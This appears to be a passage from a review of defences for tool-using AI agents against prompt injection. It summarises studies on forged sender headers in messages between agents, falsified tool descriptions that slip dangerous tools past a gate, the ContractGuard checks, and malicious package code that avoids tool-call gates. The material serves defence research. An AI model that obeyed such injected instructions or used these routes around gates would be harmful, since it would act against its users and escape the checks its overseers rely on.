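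A label that exists only as words in the prompt is weaker still. In *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), which studied messages between agents, strong warnings that a message was untrusted reduced the rate at which the model failed to refuse attacks by 56 to 61 percentage points. The warnings helped less when the attacker added a false header attributing the message to the local user. Stored memories had a larger effect than any warning, and a record of earlier success made the model more likely to comply with the attack. Labels stored outside the conversation don't depend on how the model reads them, but they also fail if the software identifies the sender from a header that the attacker can write.

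**Tool descriptions.** These checks rely on someone's description of what each tool reads, changes and sends. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, study attacks on a gate that hides a dangerous tool from the model unless the tool's description shows that the task needs it and that the agent is authorised to use it. An attacker can get past this gate without persuading the model of anything, by falsifying the description so that the dangerous tool looks like the shortest route to the user's goal. The gate then offers the tool to the model.

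Falsifying the statements about what a tool needs and produces worked every time, while falsifying only its risk rating worked on a quarter of the tools. A developer with limited time should therefore protect those statements first.

Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, checks who signed a tool's description, compares the description's important fields with a trusted copy, and compares what the tool returns with what it declared. They tried 256 combinations of alterations on each of eight dangerous tools. With no checks, only the first, or only the first two, at least one combination succeeded on each of seven tools. The eighth was one the agent could legitimately use. With all three checks, no combination succeeded on any tool.

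Two of the attacks also worked on six commercial and open models, but never when ContractGuard was in place. The tests used a simplified environment in which an action is a change to a list of facts, so they show that ContractGuard's logic is sound but don't measure its overhead.

ContractGuard's third check happens after the tool has run, so it can stop a false result from authorising the next call but can't undo a payment the tool has already made. The whole defence also depends on the trusted copy. If an attacker changes that copy, ContractGuard will replace a correct description with the attacker's version.

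Labels, evidence, replay checks and records usually all act just before a tool runs, so an action that avoids that point avoids all of them. In four of LivePI's attacks, the harmful instructions were ordinary program code in a public software package. The agent made one plausible call to install or load the package, and the code then carried out the attack without any further tool calls. All four attacks succeeded against four of the models, and two succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a gate on tool calls must also limit what a program can do once it is running.

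A careless check can also miss a harmful call that goes through the gate, because the same address or file name can be written in many ways. Aljumaily and colleagues tested each of their gates on 33 harmful variants. Simple checks on arguments would have let through 18, careful ones 6, and the task-bound gate 1.

Adding layers behind the gate can't make up for a route around it. If a share s of harmful actions avoids the gate, and the layers together miss a share m of the rest, the total share that gets through is

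s + (1 − s) × m.

With s = 0.5% and m = 0.5%, this is about 1.0%. Even if the layers caught everything that reached them, 0.5% of harmful actions would still get through, and an observer at the gate would have no record of them.
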